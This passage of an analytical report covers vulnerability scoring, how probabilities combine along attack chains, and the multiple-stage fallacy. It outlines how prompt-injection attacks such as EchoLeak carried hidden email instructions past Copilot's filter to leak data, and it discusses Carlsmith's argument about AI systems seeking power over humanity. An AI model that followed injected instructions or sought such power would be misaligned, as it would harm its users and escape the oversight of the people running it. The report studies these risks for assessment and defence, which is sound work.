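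Mell and Spring don't know the formula's margin of error, because the exploitation data needed to test it isn't public. They compared it with a list of known exploited vulnerabilities from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Selecting every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 still missed at least 40% of that list. They attribute the misses to low-probability flaws, which are so numerous that attackers still exploit many of them. They recommend using the highest of three figures for each flaw: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it appears on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

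### SSVC replaces the score with a decision

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions about a vulnerability, and the answers lead to a recommended action instead of a number. CISA (2022) uses four decision points:

- Exploitation: none known, a public demonstration, or active attacks
- Automation: whether attackers can reliably automate the attack
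- Technical impact: partial or total control of the affected software
- Mission and well-being: low, medium or high importance to essential services and the public

The four possible outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and Track* means doing the same while watching it more closely. Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible. Other organisations can use different outcomes. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, includes "Immediate", which may mean pausing normal operations, and "Defer", which means doing nothing for now.

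SSVC accounts for chains of weaknesses in its question about automation. According to CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)*, the answer is yes if attackers can reliably automate the first four stages of the kill chain, up to and including exploitation. A single effective barrier makes the answer no, and a login requirement is usually such a barrier. But if another unpatched flaw in the same system easily gives outsiders a guest account, the login no longer stops them and the answer may become yes.

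CISA also gives an example with two flaws in one product. The first lets an attacker run code, but only from inside the target's network. The second lets an attacker outside the network read sensitive information. An attacker can use that information to get into the network and then run code, so the analyst may take the second flaw into account when rating the first.

In CISA's tree, changing the answer on automation from no to yes makes the outcome more urgent in eight of the 18 combinations of the other answers. For example, a flaw under active attack that gives total control of a product of medium importance moves from Attend to Act. If the same flaw has been demonstrated publicly but not used in attacks, the outcome is Track* either way. As with a chained CVSS score, a link to another flaw can raise the priority but never lower it.

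With SSVC, analysts don't have to estimate a probability for every step. To answer yes to its question about automation, they need only a plausible path through the four stages, and CISA notes that a no doesn't mean automation is impossible. But the question doesn't distinguish a chain that nearly always works from one that works occasionally if both seem reliable enough for a yes. CISA also offers no "unknown" answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which are scarce for AI systems.

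### AIVSS and agentic AI

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

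AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP's ten factors include the agent's autonomy, its access to tools, its memory across sessions and its contact with other agents. The analyst rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

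In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1. Strong mitigations would bring it down to 4.7. OWASP advises that restricting the agent will reduce the risk more than patching the flaw when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, as it is here.

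One reason OWASP gives for the uplift is that agents can chain vulnerabilities on their own. But the formula scores each vulnerability separately, and the standard report format has no field for linking findings. The uplift is a general allowance for what an agent might do. Two flaws with the same CVSS score and factor ratings get the same result, even if only one completes a known chain. An analyst could enter a chained CVSS score as the starting point, but the scoring procedure has no step for this.

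CVSS 4.0 counts damage that spreads, using separate metrics for harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one. In another of OWASP's examples, a customer-facing agent passes on a crafted message that crashes the agents behind it. The flaw's score starts at 7.1 and ends at 9.4. OWASP also tells assessors to look for risks from combinations of agents, tools and workflows, although the formula doesn't calculate them.

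Before mitigation, the AIVSS formula has the same form as the OR rule. In the assistant example, dividing the scores by ten gives 1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.6305), or 0.708. The numbers aren't probabilities, but because the formula has this form, each additional factor pushes the score towards 10.

OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0. After the uplift, with no allowance for mitigations, seven are Critical and the other three are High. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so a team that followed the advice would have seven risks tied for first place. The version 0.8 numbers are also partly provisional, because OWASP set the 0.67 floor by consensus and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. OWASP is also working on an SSVC decision tree for AI agents, to be used alongside the scores.

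### Two chains in real systems

EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in 2025, was a way to leak data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. It closely resembled the data-leak example. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email along with other internal material. The instructions got past the filter that should have caught them, and Copilot's answer carried private data out through a channel that other controls should have closed.

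The attack combined several weaknesses but received a single CVE identifier. Scoring systems therefore treat it as one vulnerability, while FIRST's remote and local flaws count as two. The number of flaws in a chain depends partly on how people record them. MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, part of a catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes a chain, in which one weakness leads to another, from a composite, in which several weaknesses create a vulnerability only when they are all present at once.

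A single identifier is useful because its score reflects the damage from the whole attack. But the filter that failed and the channel that stayed open don't get separate ratings. If the vendor closed only the channel, the record could show the vulnerability as fixed even though attackers could still use the weakness in the filter in another chain.

The second case is a chain that an AI model found. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, used several models to look for security flaws in its own cloud platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which ran on a staging copy that held no real data. The assumed attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

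One model found a way to do this that took five steps and required nothing from the victims. The model usage cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but considered it unintuitive and unlikely to come up in a routine review. AISI reported no success rate, so the result doesn't give a probability for the chain. It does show that a five-step chain can be cheap to find, which can't be inferred from the number of steps or their individual severity scores.

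The models also rated the severity of the flaws they reported. AISI used three methods: a coding agent scanning the platform's source code, an autonomous agent probing the live staging system, and a security researcher working alongside a model. The source code scan produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but an experienced engineer found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than their labels suggested or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others already had safeguards elsewhere in the code. Scanning was the easiest method to set up, but it needed the most human work overall because senior engineers spent so much time sorting through its reports. The five-step chain came from the other two methods, in which the model could try a step on the running system and build on what worked.

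## When steps succeed or fail together

Vulnerability scores mostly rate one flaw at a time, so they leave out how success at one step changes the odds at the next. An attacker who has got past one defence is probably more skilled than average or attacking a company with weak security, and either makes the later steps easier. A factor like these, which makes several steps succeed or fail together, is called a common cause. Ignoring a common cause can distort the estimated probability of the whole chain more than a bad estimate of any single step.

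### Two kinds of attacker

Suppose a chain has five steps, and skilled and unskilled attackers are equally common. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, and an unskilled attacker with probability 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

The right method is to multiply the step probabilities for each type of attacker, then average the results. Skilled attackers complete the chain in 59% of attempts (0.9⁵) and unskilled attackers in 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). The average is 29.5%.

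The analyst's estimate for each step was correct. Raising one estimate from 0.5 to 1 would only double the plain product, to 6.25%, while accounting for attacker skill gives a probability more than nine times the original product.

The chain rule also gives the right answer if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The first step has a probability of 0.5. Of the attackers who pass it, 90% are skilled, so the second step has a probability of 0.82. Almost everyone left after that is skilled, so the last three steps have probabilities of 0.890, 0.899 and 0.900. The product is again 29.5%.

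The general result, for n steps that all have the same probability p for a given attacker and are otherwise independent, is:

E[pⁿ] ≥ (E[p])ⁿ

E stands for the average over attackers. The left side is the true chain probability and the right side is the plain product. For two steps, they differ by exactly the variance of p across attackers. In the example, p is always 0.4 away from its average, so the variance is 0.16, and a two-step chain succeeds in 41% of attempts instead of 25%. The relative gap grows quickly with chain length. With ten steps, the plain product is 0.1% and the true figure is 17.4%. Even if the steps have different probabilities, the plain product is too low when a common cause moves all of them in the same direction.

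Without information about how the steps depend on each other, their individual probabilities only give a range for how often the whole chain succeeds, and that range can be wide. If each of five steps succeeds in half of all attempts, the chain could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 50% of attempts. It reaches 50% if the same attempts succeed at every step.

The 29.5% is an average over two very different groups, and no attacker in the example has that chance of success. A defence that stopped every unskilled attacker but no skilled ones would hardly change the number of successful attacks, because skilled attackers carry out nearly all of them.

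### When one success makes another less likely

Dependence can also make the plain product too high. In the data-leak example, an outsider plants text that an AI agent reads, and the agent has to follow the text without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt command works on the agent 90% of the time but escapes notice only 10% of the time, and that these rates are swapped for a subtle hint. If outsiders use the two equally often, each step succeeds in half of all attempts, so the plain product is 25%. The true figure is 9% for either kind of text.

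Ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, face a similar trade-off. A group that stays in a network longer can reach more machines, but it gives defenders more time to notice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a finding by the security company Secureworks that the average stay fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought this was probably because the groups wanted to avoid detection, and said they were choosing simpler operations over encrypting a large company's entire network. If an analyst assumes both the reach of a long stay and the low detection risk of a short one, the result is an attack that few groups can carry out.

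### What nuclear engineers learned about backups

Nuclear engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when they began to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates risk by assigning probabilities to the events in accident sequences. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a large early example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch according to whether each safety system works or fails. In a severe accident, one backup after another fails. If the backups are independent, each additional one makes the accident far less likely.

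A common-cause failure is one event that disables several components at once. Rausand and Lundteigen say in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures matter because they can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing duplicates in case one breaks.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 knocked out a variety of systems that were supposed to be independent. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, call it the most serious accident at a US commercial light-water reactor up to that time. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. By then the only source of replacement water was a pump built for another purpose and too small for the job in the long run. The staff repaired the valves in time and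 shut the reactor down safely.

An appendix to the NRC's study analysed the fire as a series of random events, assuming that the last four valves could have failed at any moment. It calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner than they did. Lewis and colleagues rejected this calculation because the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and stopped working when frequent use had emptied it. They point out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just travelled 250 miles on a full tank of fuel would have a fair chance of travelling 500 on the next one.

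Lewis and colleagues listed "inadequate treatment of common cause failure" among the reasons the study's accident probabilities might be too low. Other features might have made the probabilities too high, such as leaving out operators' ability to improvise, which the staff at Browns Ferry had shown. Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell which effect was larger, but were certain that the study's stated margins of error were too small. They still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, although one member, von Hippel, doubted that it could show with much confidence that a core melt was very unlikely. Where data was lacking, they advised using the trees to map how accidents could unfold, and stating the limits of knowledge without pressure to put a number on everything.

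Engineers can allow for common causes with the beta-factor model, which attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a cause that disables the whole group. If each of n components fails with probability q, then approximately:

P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The table uses invented numbers for pumps that each fail 1% of the time, with 10% of those failures due to a common cause.

| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 10% |
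|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

Adding a second pump makes a total failure about nine times less likely. If the pumps failed independently, it would be a hundred times less likely. A third pump adds almost nothing, because the probability of total failure can't fall below βq, or 0.1%, however many pumps there are. At that point the engineer gains more by removing the common cause than by adding another pump.

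The model is crude. It assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual. But at Browns Ferry, seven valves failed hours before the other four. Rausand and Lundteigen list several more elaborate models. Accounting for common causes can also overstate the risk. The NRC has since found that uncertainties in its common-cause modelling do this in some cases, and has revised its guidance on which components belong in the same group.

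The same arithmetic applies to layered defences against an attacker. Suppose a company screens the text that its agent reads with two filters, each of which misses 10% of malicious text. If the filters are independent, 1% of malicious text gets past both. If both run on the same language model, and a fifth of each filter's misses come from blind spots in that model, 2.6% gets past both. A third filter on the same model would lower this only to about 2.1%, while adding a third independent filter to the independent pair would lower the 1% to 0.1%.

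### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

The research organisation SaferAI applied PRA to AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. It modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that lists 14 tactics, or objectives, and many techniques for achieving them. SaferAI decided against attack trees because no single network could represent a whole class of targets, there was little data on particular networks, and a tree would have needed too many expert estimates. Each scenario is a single chain of the tactics the attack requires. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if they all do.

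SaferAI's most fully documented example is ransomware against firms with about 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are skilled groups of about ten people who steal a firm's data and encrypt it. The baseline estimates assume that AI gives them no real help. The last column shows the most likely values with the best AI of October 2025, as estimated by a language model playing several experts.

| Tactic | What the group has to do | Baseline | With AI |
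|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find a firm with a vulnerable application | 100% | 100% |
| Resource development | Obtain malware and other tools | 100% | 100% |
| Initial access | Break in through the application | 60% | 66% |
| Execution | Run its own code | 50% | 61% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Discovery | Map the network | 85% | not re-estimated |
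| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Collection | Gather valuable files | 90% | not re-estimated |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its malware | 90% | not re-estimated |
| Exfiltration | Send the files out | 85% | not re-estimated |
| Impact | Encrypt the firm's data | 80% | 82% |
| Whole chain | | 6.4% | about 10% |

SaferAI didn't re-estimate tactics whose baseline was 85% or more, so the 10% figure uses their baselines. Each of the five AI estimates is at most 11 percentage points above its baseline, but together they raise the chain probability by about 60%.

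SaferAI assumes that about 10 such groups each make about 200 attempts a year. If 6.4% succeed, those 2,000 attempts lead to 128 successful attacks, or about one a month for each group. An attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average: $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, averaged over all victims, about 30% of whom pay. The total is about $102 million a year. Each attempt will probably fail, but the groups can keep operating even if fifteen out of sixteen do. The attempts are mostly on different firms rather than repeated attempts on the same one.

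The average is 128 whether or not the attempts are independent, because averages add up either way. Dependence does affect how much the number varies from year to year. A newly published flaw in a popular program could make hundreds of attempts succeed in the same month, so an insurer that planned for about 128 attacks every year would be unprepared for a year like that.

The inputs are uncertain, and their errors may be related. SaferAI gives a range for each baseline estimate, such as 20% to 90% for execution. The chain probability would be 0.1% if every true value were at the bottom of its range and 43% if every one were at the top. Independent errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the chain probability far from both extremes. But one mistaken belief, for example about how closely small firms monitor their networks, could push most of the estimates in the same direction.

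The number of attempts isn't independent of the chain probability either. Attackers publish little about their failures, so SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per year in three indirect ways. It got 150 from the groups' working capacity and 400 from the pace of success needed to keep a group motivated. Records of past attacks suggested about 35 successes a year for ten people, which means 350 attempts at a success rate of about 10%. If the true success rate were 5%, this last method would give 700 attempts but still 35 successes, so an error in the chain probability would cancel out. SaferAI gave most weight to working capacity and settled on 200 attempts, so such an error would only partly cancel out in its estimate.

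### Is it enough to condition on the previous step?

The chain rule requires the probability of each step given that all earlier steps have succeeded. SaferAI asks experts only for the probability of each tactic given success at the previous one. It argues that the two are equivalent because the attack fails if any tactic fails.

That argument doesn't establish the claim. A failed tactic does end the attack, but the chain rule requires the probability that the third tactic succeeds among attempts that have passed the first two. Whether "the second succeeded" already implies "the first succeeded" depends on what the question means.

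On one reading, an attacker can't reach the second tactic without completing the first. Every attempt that has passed the second has then passed both, so conditioning on the second alone is the same as conditioning on both. An expert who imagines a group that has got that far will give the right kind of estimate.

An expert might instead consider only the two tactics and ask how often attackers who can do the second can also do the third. In the example of skilled and unskilled attackers, the answer is 0.82 for every step after the first, so the chain probability is 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or 22.6%. This is much closer to the true 29.5% than the plain 3.1%, but still too low, because each estimate accounts only for the step just before it and ignores what earlier successes revealed about the attacker's skill.

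The method does worse when an unrelated step separates two related ones. Suppose that, between getting the agent to follow the text and staying unnoticed, the outsider has to reach private data, which works half the time with either kind of text. On the second reading, the estimate for staying unnoticed is 0.5, because reaching the data doesn't indicate which kind of text the outsider used. The three steps then multiply to 12.5%, but the true figure is 4.5%. The calculation loses all of the dependence between the related steps, which makes the attack look nearly three times as likely as it is.

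SaferAI allows for the second reading by noting that the tactics need not follow the order of the attack. Command and control comes after collection in the list, but a group needs contact with its malware well before it can collect files. If collection has succeeded, command and control should be close to certain, yet its baseline is 90%. If the estimates for the earlier tactics already account for the need for contact, the model counts that obstacle twice. Counting it once would raise the chain probability from 6.4% to 7.1%.

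Other baseline estimates do take account of earlier success. The 65% for lateral movement assumes that the group already has administrator rights. SaferAI also counts poor backups mainly under lateral movement to avoid counting them again under impact. It left out defence evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection, reasoning that the other estimates already include the chance of getting caught. Adjustments like these matter more than the formula, because the accuracy of the product depends on the conditions that the estimators assumed for each step.

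### Benchmarks and experts as common causes

SaferAI accounts directly for one common cause, the AI's capability. Experts estimate each factor separately for each capability level, measured by the AI's score on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. The model then multiplies the estimates for the same score. This is like calculating the 59% for skilled attackers separately from the figure for unskilled ones. If a more capable AI makes every step easier, the estimates rise together.

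Conditioning on a score removes only the dependence that comes from AI capability, and only as far as the benchmark measures the relevant skill. SaferAI admits that neither benchmark suits lateral movement or ransom negotiation well. Defining the scenario narrowly, by type of attacker and size of firm, holds some other common causes constant, but small firms still differ in how well they protect themselves. The same monitoring software and few security staff might stop the group at execution, privilege escalation, discovery, lateral movement or impact. A group that has run its code has therefore probably found a badly monitored firm.

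The effect on this chain may be modest. Suppose that execution and privilege escalation each succeed 90% of the time in half the firms, and 10% and 50% of the time, respectively, in the other half. The averages match the baseline values of 50% and 70%, but the two steps together succeed in 43% of attempts instead of 35%, and the whole chain in 7.9% instead of 6.4%. The increase would be larger if the firm's security also affected the later tactics, but those are already likely to succeed, so their success rates have less room to vary.

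An analyst can represent such a factor in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others. SaferAI's model is a simple Bayesian network, but it can't be used to infer the odds of one tactic from success at another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes larger networks that update every estimate when new evidence arrives. If such a network had a node for the firm's security, with arrows to several tactics, success at one tactic would raise the odds for the others. This requires more estimates, because the analyst needs a probability for each tactic at each level of security. Touzet and colleagues also suggest copulas, functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen amount of dependence.

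Dependence also comes from the experts. Someone who thinks attackers are generally capable will give high estimates for most tactics. SaferAI preserves this pattern by simulating one expert at a time and drawing every factor from that person's answers. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.9 for each of five steps and another gives 0.1. If all five estimates come from the same expert, the average probability that every step succeeds is 29.5%. If each estimate comes from a randomly chosen expert, it is 3.1%. The same issue arises with reviewers' probability estimates for Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe.

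Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the dependence between that person's beliefs, which differs from the dependence between events in an attack. If all the experts agreed on an average firm but ignored the differences between firms, sampling one expert at a time wouldn't correct the omission.

Four cybersecurity experts helped SaferAI choose the nine scenarios, and an expert reviewed each baseline model. However, a panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used estimates from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

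SaferAI compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower, and the human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as theirs. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another. If human experts would have disagreed more about the eight scenarios that simulated experts estimated, those estimates have too little of the spread that raises the average chain probability above the simple product of the step probabilities.

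Narrow estimates may also explain why expected harm in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, was lower with the AI of October 2025 than without it. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if the most likely value stays the same, so at least part of the apparent fall in risk comes from the estimation method.

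### What the model leaves out

Each scenario has only one attack path. The ransomware group must get in through a vulnerable application, but SaferAI cites a survey in which only about 29% of attacks on firms of this size began with a vulnerability. SaferAI allows for this by counting only the groups that use that route. The 6.4% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the route, but it is too low for the chance that a determined group gets into a given firm. A group that fails at the application could buy a stolen password.

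The model assumes that firms keep the same protections however capable the attackers' AI becomes. SaferAI justifies this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders did respond, the estimates for more capable AI would be too high. A shared response, such as one software vendor's update to thousands of firms, would also act as a common cause in the defenders' favour, because it would lower many attempts' chances of success at the same time.

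The model has no partial success either. A group that steals a firm's files but fails to encrypt them counts as having failed, although it can still threaten to publish the files, and some ransomware groups have given up encryption. In the baseline, 8.0% of attempts get as far as sending the files out and 6.4% go on to encrypt the data, so the total leaves out about 32 data thefts a year. A group that leaves traces while breaking in may continue but is more likely to be caught later. The model loses that link between the steps because it records the break-in simply as a success.

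SaferAI describes its figures as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, annual harm in its simulations ranges from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. SaferAI considers the models more useful for comparing and prioritizing risks. However, a common cause that affects one scenario more than another can also change their ranking.

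## Does splitting a threat into stages make it look too unlikely?

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if the estimates are good. Some critics argue that people consistently estimate these probabilities too low. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them into a small number. Most of the debate since then has been about whether AI will cause a global catastrophe, but the objection applies equally to an attack on a company's network.

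### Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination

Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

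By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance. Yudkowsky blames three habits for errors like this.

One problem is that people update too little when they imagine the earlier stages passed. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured Trump in the spring of 2016 as the same weak candidate he had seemed in 2015. But a candidate who survives four unlikely stages is probably stronger than he looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 15% chance Trump was an exceptional campaigner who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 85% chance he was an ordinary one who would pass each stage half the time. If he passed the first four stages, his chance of passing the last two would be 61%. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule about conditional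 probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one.

People also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't think this omission mattered much to Silver's forecast, although Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage.

Finally, people avoid probabilities near 1. The market price in March implied about 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up. Avoiding such figures makes the total much too low when there are many stages. If an event has an 80% chance and an analyst splits it into ten equally likely stages, each one needs a probability of 97.8%. An analyst who never goes above 90% gets a total of 35%, and a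 sceptic could lower it further by adding stages.

The Silver example is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Using the market's 74% for the last two stages combined, and keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four, raises the forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%. Besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, traders had seen how much he was winning by and against whom. In a retrospective quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". A 12% chance over six equal stages means about 70% at each, so by Silver's later standard his 50% for the early stages was also too low.

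Silver blamed his error on having "acted like a pundit" instead of building a proper statistical model. Wang (2016) agrees in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and says the data had long pointed towards Trump. Silver did revise the forecast, which stood at 12% or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted (Morris, 2016). Even if Trump had by then passed the first two stages, the original figures would have implied only about 6%. A single outcome can't settle whether a method is biased, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

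### Carlsmith's six premises

The fallacy has mattered most in the dispute over an argument about power-seeking AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones.

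| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
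| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before anyone deploys a system. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of the whole human species.

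Carlsmith did not intend the 5% to be precise. With low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He also tried sampling from a range for each premise, an approach that the later essay *Dissolving AI Risk* develops. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the premises' probabilities are enough to reach 10%. For example, the product reaches 10% if the first five rise to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% and the last stays at 95%.

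Carlsmith anticipated this objection, warning that readers may find it hard to imagine how they would update if the earlier premises were true, that adding premises tends to lower the result, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. For that last reason, Carlsmith treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

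### The charge against Carlsmith and the reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks these warnings didn't go far enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of about 50%, so an argument with n stages will get a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of stages.

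Soares gave the premises of a three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he quickly wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. So even a critic on guard against the fallacy got a lower number from more stages. But Soares expected this result before doing the exercise, and his rounding to the nearest 5% could explain the gap by itself. The unrounded probabilities could multiply to anything from 71% to 83% for three premises and from 59% to 77% for six.

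The three-premise version, in Carlsmith's appendix, merges the later steps. Its premises are that APS systems will be feasible (65%), that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that the dangerous ones will cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original estimate. If the number of stages were driving the estimate, it should have risen towards 12.5%. The test is weak, however, because Carlsmith supplied both sets of numbers, tried to keep them consistent, and admitted he was used to thinking in six premises.

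Carlsmith also restated the argument as reasons why humanity will be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replies that this changes only the wording. Survival still needs only one of the premises for catastrophe to fail, so moderate probabilities push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. He proposes a real reversal, in which survival requires all three of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60%, which are no more extreme than Carlsmith's numbers, would put the chance of survival at 22.5% and the risk of catastrophe at 77.5%.

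The estimate therefore depends far more on which outcome is assumed to require every stage than on whether there are three stages or six. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for example if the problem were easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve. He accepts that catastrophe could likewise happen if one of his own premises were false, but doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

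Carlsmith's broader defence is that a claim with few premises can hide how much it assumes. A forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly still depends on all the same steps, but never has to examine them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives an example in its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It finds that the book's case rests on three stated premises and two equally important unstated ones, which the book barely defends. A reader who estimated only the three stated premises would leave two probabilities out of the multiplication.

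In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that some claims really are conjunctions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the stages. Where a hidden factor links the stages, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate premise. This keeps the stages, but the forecaster no longer has to work out the update in their head. For Silver's forecast, it means estimating how likely Trump was to be an exceptional campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if he was one and if he wasn't. With the invented numbers above, the answer is 9.3%, close to the range Silver later thought right.

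### What the reviewers' estimates show

Carlsmith's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also asked reviewers of the report for rough subjective probabilities of loosely defined claims (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, converts their answers to log-odds and calculates the correlation between each pair of stages across the reviewers. Of the fifteen correlations among the six stages, thirteen were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of thirteen or more being positive would be 0.4%.

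The author rightly warns against trusting that figure. The fifteen coefficients come from only six sets of estimates, so they aren't independent. One reviewer who gives much higher probabilities than the rest at every stage can make all fifteen positive. Soares was such a reviewer. The author had only three-premise figures for him, and so had to spread each of his two 95% estimates evenly over the two or three stages it covered. This gave Soares about 98% at five stages in a row. Log-odds stretch differences near 100%, which increases his influence further.

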